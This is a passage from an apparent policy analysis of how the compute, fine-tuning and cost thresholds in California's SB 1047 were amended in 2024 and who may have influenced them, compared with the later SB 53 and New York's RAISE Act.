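The 5 June version also contained the first threshold for fine-tuning. Until then, a modified copy of a model always counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer kept most of the responsibility for it. Under Wiener's change, the copy stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing used for the original. No request for the 25% figure has been identified.

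The 25% threshold lasted about two weeks. At its hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing it with a fixed amount, 3×10^25 operations. This would have raised the threshold to 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but lowered it to 3% for a model ten times larger. For very large models, responsibility would therefore have shifted from the original developer to the fine-tuner after much less fine-tuning.

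The staff weren't confident about the new number either. They used leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour, and the staff estimated that those examples would total roughly 200,000 tokens. If so little extra training could make a safe model dangerous, a threshold of nearly a third of the original computing would leave the first developer responsible for changes it could not foresee.

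They dealt with this uncertainty by letting the proposed Frontier Model Division revise both compute thresholds from 2027. The division would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards, and target the models most likely to enable critical harms. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

For new models, the Division could have raised the compute threshold as far as the evidence allowed, perhaps exempting some of the companies it oversaw. It had little room to lower the threshold because of the separate cost threshold of $100 million, which buys about 7.2×10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour. If industry had later captured the Division, as Carpenter's idea of corrosive capture would predict, it could have weakened the law by having the compute threshold raised.

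In June, the fine-tuning rule had no such floor. The Division could in principle have lowered the 3×10^25 figure until ordinary startups that adapted a covered model became responsible for the result. Andreessen Horowitz had found a real weakness in this rule, but it was wrong to complain that the Division could act without "guardrails", because the text limited how the Division could use its power.

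The committee also abolished the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. CalChamber had called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that developers had to judge a model before training it but could not test a model that did not yet exist. The staff agreed that the arrangement was confusing, but removing the exemption left CalChamber's members worse off, because all covered models then faced the full set of duties.

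This is the only known amendment of the summer that clearly increased the number of models subject to the bill's main duties. The staff reasoned that a law based on the risk of very large models should not exempt some of them. They did not say the idea came from the sponsors.

### The August fine-tuning threshold

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Thirteen days later, Wiener announced that nobody would become responsible for a model by fine-tuning it unless they spent more than $10 million. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* called this a permanent threshold that no agency could change, and said it would further protect open-source AI.

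The amendment closely matches the objection, and the dates are consistent with a link. But Wiener also had his own reason to make the change. In his letter of 1 July, he had told the investors that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That was not quite true of fine-tuned models, and adding a minimum cost brought the text closer to what he had told them. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers in general, and the 2 August letter was probably not the only complaint.

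At first the amendment would have exempted almost nobody. In the example above, fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations costs about $42 million, far above the new $10 million threshold. That threshold would have had an effect only if the price fell below about $0.48 per chip-hour or the agency lowered the compute threshold. The amendment was mainly protection against a future regulator, which is what Andreessen Horowitz had said startups needed. At $2 per chip-hour, the agency could still have extended the rule down to about 7.2×10^24 operations, where fine-tuning would cost $10 million.

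The firm had made two other claims about fine-tuning, both mistaken, and Wiener had no reason to make concessions on either. It counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as a sign of how many the bill would soon cover, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no covered model existed yet. It also said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Under the June amendments, a person became a developer only by training or fine-tuning with enough computing to reach a threshold.

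A second amendment dealt with open models whose fine-tuning history was unknown. A startup that downloaded a model others had already fine-tuned might worry that its own small addition would push the total over the limit. Calvin explained that a person would have duties only after personally doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning.

The new cost threshold also seems to have left a mistake in the bill's final text. The definition of a covered model's "derivatives" includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the original developer would have had no duties for the cheapest modified copies.

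Calvin's account shows that the aim was to exempt small fine-tuners, so a court might not have applied the wording literally. If a court had done so, companies that released their models freely, including Meta, would have gained most. Nothing suggests that anyone asked for the mistake in the wording.

### Concessions on duties

Most of the August amendments changed what covered developers had to do or what they risked, not who was covered. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division, removed the perjury provision and changed the legal standard to "reasonable care". Wiener also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, dropped the requirement for uniform prices, and let developers settle on specific safety tests just before release instead of before training. A company planning to spend $100 million on a model still had to comply after these changes.

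Some of the August amendments made the bill stricter, so the package was not simply a win for industry. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with confidential parts removed. The state would have issued binding rules for auditors, who could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting what they found.

Anthropic got much of what it wanted. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic's proposals included holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing the law before any harm occurred. The August limit on civil penalties brought the bill closer to that proposal. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

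Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the new text was about "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic's role is the best-documented case of an AI company influencing SB 1047, because the company made a dated request, the bill's author acknowledged it, and the text changed within a month.

Anthropic's known request would have made enforcement lighter for every covered developer, including OpenAI and Google, which is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic used the bill to hold back its competitors. Anthropic might have proposed changes to the thresholds too, but no such proposal is confirmed.

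### How strong each link is

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each change's likely source. "Documented" means that someone who made or worked on the change explained where it came from. "Consistent in timing" means that a matching request came before the change, but nobody has confirmed that the two are connected.

| Change | Date of version | Earlier request or explanation | Link |
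|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 | 7 February | Federal executive order, October 2023 | Documented for the number; unknown who suggested copying it |
| "Similar performance" clause removed | 5 June | CalChamber's coalition and the Senate Judiciary Committee, by 2 April | Consistent in timing |
| Cost threshold of $100 million | 5 June | Complaints about startups, according to Calvin | Documented for the reason; unknown who complained |
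| Fine-tuning threshold of 25% | 5 June | None identified | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25, and power to revise computing figures | 20 June | Assembly committee's staff, 18 June | Documented |
| Limited duty exemption abolished | 20 June | Assembly committee's staff, 18 June | Documented |
| Fine-tuning cost threshold of $10 million | 19 August | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Consistent in timing |
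| Power to revise moved to an existing agency | 19 August | Worries about the cost of a new institution, according to Calvin | Documented for the reason; unknown who complained |

The strongest evidence links the threshold changes to legislative staff and a federal order. Opponents of the bill probably influenced two changes to its scope, each of which either narrowed it or protected companies from a later widening. No threshold change can be traced to a sponsor's request. This is weaker evidence against the sponsors' influence than it may seem, because they helped write the bill and could suggest changes without sending a letter.

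### Requests that failed

CalChamber's coalition objected in April to treating a model's size as a measure of its risk, saying this made the bill both too broad and too narrow. The legislature kept the size test, though Newsom later gave a similar reason for his veto. Andreessen Horowitz tried to remove the state's power to revise the compute thresholds, but Wiener only moved that power to another agency.

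The bill's supporters also had requests turned down. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked Wiener in the spring to remove the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and from crimes committed by an AI model acting on its own. It argued that nobody could estimate such a figure in early testing. It also wanted property damage from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to count. The final bill kept the $500 million minimum and still counted harm from those weapons only if it caused mass casualties.

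Jaan Tallinn, the CAIS Action Fund's largest publicly named donor, co-founded the institute, so this is a rare documented request from an organisation close to the bill's funders. The institute had more success with its requests about duties. It had asked for audits, either independent or by the Frontier Model Division. The Senate committee's staff took up the idea, and the Assembly committee made independent audits compulsory in June.

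Anthropic wrote that "many others" of its amendments had failed, but did not say in its summary which ones mattered most. It is unknown whether Meta or Y Combinator asked for particular thresholds. OpenAI announced its opposition on 21 August, after Wiener had settled the last of the thresholds, so the announcement cannot have influenced them. Google's request would be the most useful to see, because Google told legislators in early July that it opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. It presumably had specific changes in mind, and there was still time to make them.

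## Later laws compared: the thresholds in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two later laws offer a rough test of who shaped SB 1047's thresholds. Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws regulate the largest AI models, but their backers were partly different from SB 1047's. If one sponsor or donor had set SB 1047's thresholds, the thresholds should be different in later laws which that sponsor or donor did not back.

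The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations in both laws. The money tests changed, and so did most of the duties.

### SB 53's supporters and opponents

The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis dated 11 September. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The CAIS Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047, did not sponsor SB 53 and is not on the analysis's long list of supporters, for reasons that are unknown.

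Donors linked to effective altruism stayed involved after the organisation dropped out. Jaan Tallinn still funded Encode, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, supported the bill. Secure AI Project's funding is unconfirmed. The comparison can therefore show what happened when one organisation left, but not what happens without the movement's money.

The companies' positions changed more. Anthropic was not among SB 53's supporters in July, but by September it had written to legislators in favour, saying the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, "creating a level playing field". The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. CalChamber, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming SB 53, according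 to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a reposted news report. The company argued that businesses meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state rules.

### How SB 53's thresholds changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill seems to have started with a version of SB 1047's cost threshold. In a letter quoted in July, Chamber of Progress still attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the text then before the committee had none, so the group had probably written about an earlier version.

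In July Wiener expanded SB 53 from a bill on CalCompute and whistleblowers into a broader transparency bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate's 37–0 vote came before this change, so it is weak evidence of support for the thresholds. The new text applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with no financial threshold. From 2027 the Attorney General could redefine which developers were covered, but only to include well-resourced developers at the frontier.

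On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million. It noted that Anthropic had mentioned the same figure when describing its own proposal for transparency rules, published nine days earlier. No other threshold in these laws has such a clear link to an AI company. The test exempted smaller developers but did not reduce Anthropic's own duties, because the company earned far more than $100 million a year.

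Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and divided the duties into two tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and comply with whistleblower protections. Only developers whose revenue also exceeded the threshold had to publish and follow a detailed safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* confirms that the final law uses both thresholds.

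This change both narrowed and widened the bill's coverage. Under the July amendments, a developer with revenue below $100 million had no duties, however large its model. The September text gave such developers a few duties, although the civil penalty that the staff described applied only to large developers.

The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine the thresholds. Instead, the California Department of Technology would send the legislature recommendations each year. Opponents of SB 53 got a change much like the one Andreessen Horowitz had failed to win in 2024.

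Nobody is known to have asked for the $500 million figure. CalChamber's coalition wanted a test based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. It pointed out that small companies could build dangerous models and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Taken literally, that argument would have meant more duties for small competitors, which a large company might want as a barrier to entry. But a risk-based test could also have exempted many large models that their developers considered safe, so the coalition's members had another reason to prefer it.

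Replacing a training-cost test with a revenue test shifts the burden towards established companies. A startup that earns $50 million a year and spends $200 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had all the duties in SB 1047, but it has only the basic ones under SB 53. A company that earns $2 billion a year and trains a similar model for $70 million would have been exempt from SB 1047, but it has all the duties in SB 53.

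### What the governor's experts advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the largest models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Their final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse a bill or recommend a numerical threshold.

The group thought no single measure would suit every purpose. It advised that compute thresholds, if legislators used them at all, might work best as "an initial filter" to find developers who deserved closer attention. It still considered training compute perhaps the most attractive of the cost measures, because money and data are hard to compare between companies. It also wanted the state to be able to update the numbers and replace the measures.

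The group was wary of general thresholds based on a developer's size. These could miss a small company with a powerful model, or catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. But it accepted that an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers might be appropriate if the aim was to protect startups.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The committee's staff cited the group's doubts about compute as a reason to add a revenue test, although the group had also warned about such tests. The final two-tier design does use compute as a first filter. But SB 53 leaves every revision to the legislature, which fits less well with the group's wish for thresholds the state could readily update.

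Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, which could make a critic suspicious of her role. The group's doubts about compute thresholds resembled the firm's, but its warning against exempting small developers did not suit the firm, which campaigned for "Little Tech".

### The duties that opponents weakened

The September amendments made larger changes to SB 53's duties. They removed the yearly independent audits that the committee had added in July, which would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or about $10 million for the cheapest new model it covered. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and required developers to report the theft of a model only if it led to death or injury.

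The committee's staff wrote that these changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The coalition's July letter had objected to covering contractors and to the Attorney General's power over the thresholds. It had also asked that companies be able to use their existing model reports, known as model cards, instead of writing new ones. The September text met all three requests. Because of the staff's explanation, the link between the coalition's requests and these changes is stronger than most of the links found for SB 1047's thresholds.

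The opponents did not get everything they asked for. In September, the coalition was still asking for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. OpenAI got something close to part of its request, since the state's Office of Emergency Services may now designate federal rules that are at least as strict as SB 53's. There is no record that OpenAI's letter caused this.

Wiener said in late August that he was negotiating with technology opponents, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The content of those talks remains private. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the committee released no records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff, and that Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes when a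 reporter asked him in November.

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the RAISE Act. New York's records do not list outside sponsors the way California's do.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California committee's staff described RAISE as requiring audits, but they cited an earlier version of the bill, so their description is not good evidence of what passed.

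Technology companies lobbied against the bill while Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. She proposed replacing nearly all of it with a text modelled on SB 53. The legislators resisted and kept some stricter provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to enforce the law. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after the legislators agreed to amend it in the next session.

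The agreed text defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's law does. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In September, Winshell (2025) had suggested in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that New York's bill might withstand the industry's lobbying better than California's, but the bill did so only in part.

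It is unconfirmed which companies asked Hochul for the changes, or whether any of them asked for the revenue test. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law after she signed it. The industry's largest political network nevertheless spent millions the next year to keep Bores out of Congress.

### The three laws side by side

The table separates the two versions of the RAISE Act. "Unconfirmed" means that no reliable record has been identified.

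| Law | Outside sponsors | Company positions | Compute test | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable; Musk supported | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, reasonable care, yearly audits |
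| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Anthropic supported; OpenAI preferred federal or European standards; main trade groups opposed | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Unconfirmed | Technology companies lobbied against it | 10^26 operations | More than $100 million spent on computing | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk |
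| RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | Unconfirmed | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours |

### Limits of the comparison

Three laws are a small sample, and they are not independent. Hochul took California's law as her model, so New York's $500 million test is weak evidence of what the state's own lobbyists or legislators would have chosen. The compute threshold also has a common source, since SB 1047's was copied from President Biden's executive order and later drafters had an obvious precedent.

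The duties also differed. A company may accept a threshold in a law that mainly requires it to publish documents, yet fight the same threshold in one that exposes it to lawsuits over a catastrophe. OpenAI's friendlier response to the RAISE Act therefore does not show that it had changed its mind about the 10^26 threshold.

Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, and Wiener needed him to sign the next. Wiener may have made concessions because of what Newsom had written in 2024, regardless of what the companies were saying in 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 a "watered-down" bill, designed to follow independent advice without alarming its industry critics. If that is right, the industry influenced the draft before anyone asked for an amendment.

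Federal politics gave both states another reason for caution. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure that would have blocked state AI laws. President Trump still ordered the Justice Department on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. Hochul could reasonably have preferred to match California's law instead of defending a stricter one alone.

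Wiener also believed that industry money lay behind the federal pressure. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he described earlier attempts to block state laws as Trump "rewarding his funders". If he was right, the federal pressure was partly industry influence, but his remark is an accusation, not evidence that any payment led to the policy.

### What this means for the three capture claims

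Wiener kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, after the CAIS Action Fund had stopped sponsoring his bills. This slightly weakens the claim that effective-altruist donors captured SB 1047, at least as an explanation of its compute threshold. The evidence is modest because two of the original sponsors and some of the same donors remained.

The comparison gives mixed evidence on whether leading AI companies shape such laws to burden their rivals. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, and the committee adopted a revenue figure that Anthropic had just proposed, which is better evidence of a company influencing a threshold than anything found for SB 1047. But the revenue test protected small developers, which is the opposite of the barrier critics had described in 2024. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large competitors that did less safety work, but that would be a different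 complaint and would not show that Anthropic had wanted SB 1047.

The later laws strengthen the claim of corrosive capture. In both states, companies or their trade groups pressed for a lighter law, and officials then removed duties and cut penalties. In California, the staff said openly that these changes were a response to the opposition's concerns. The money tests also changed in ways that spared smaller companies the full duties, but none of the changes took OpenAI, Google or Meta out of either law's reach, so the largest companies gained from the lighter duties. This makes it more plausible that the industry's pressure mattered in 2024 too, although it cannot show why Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
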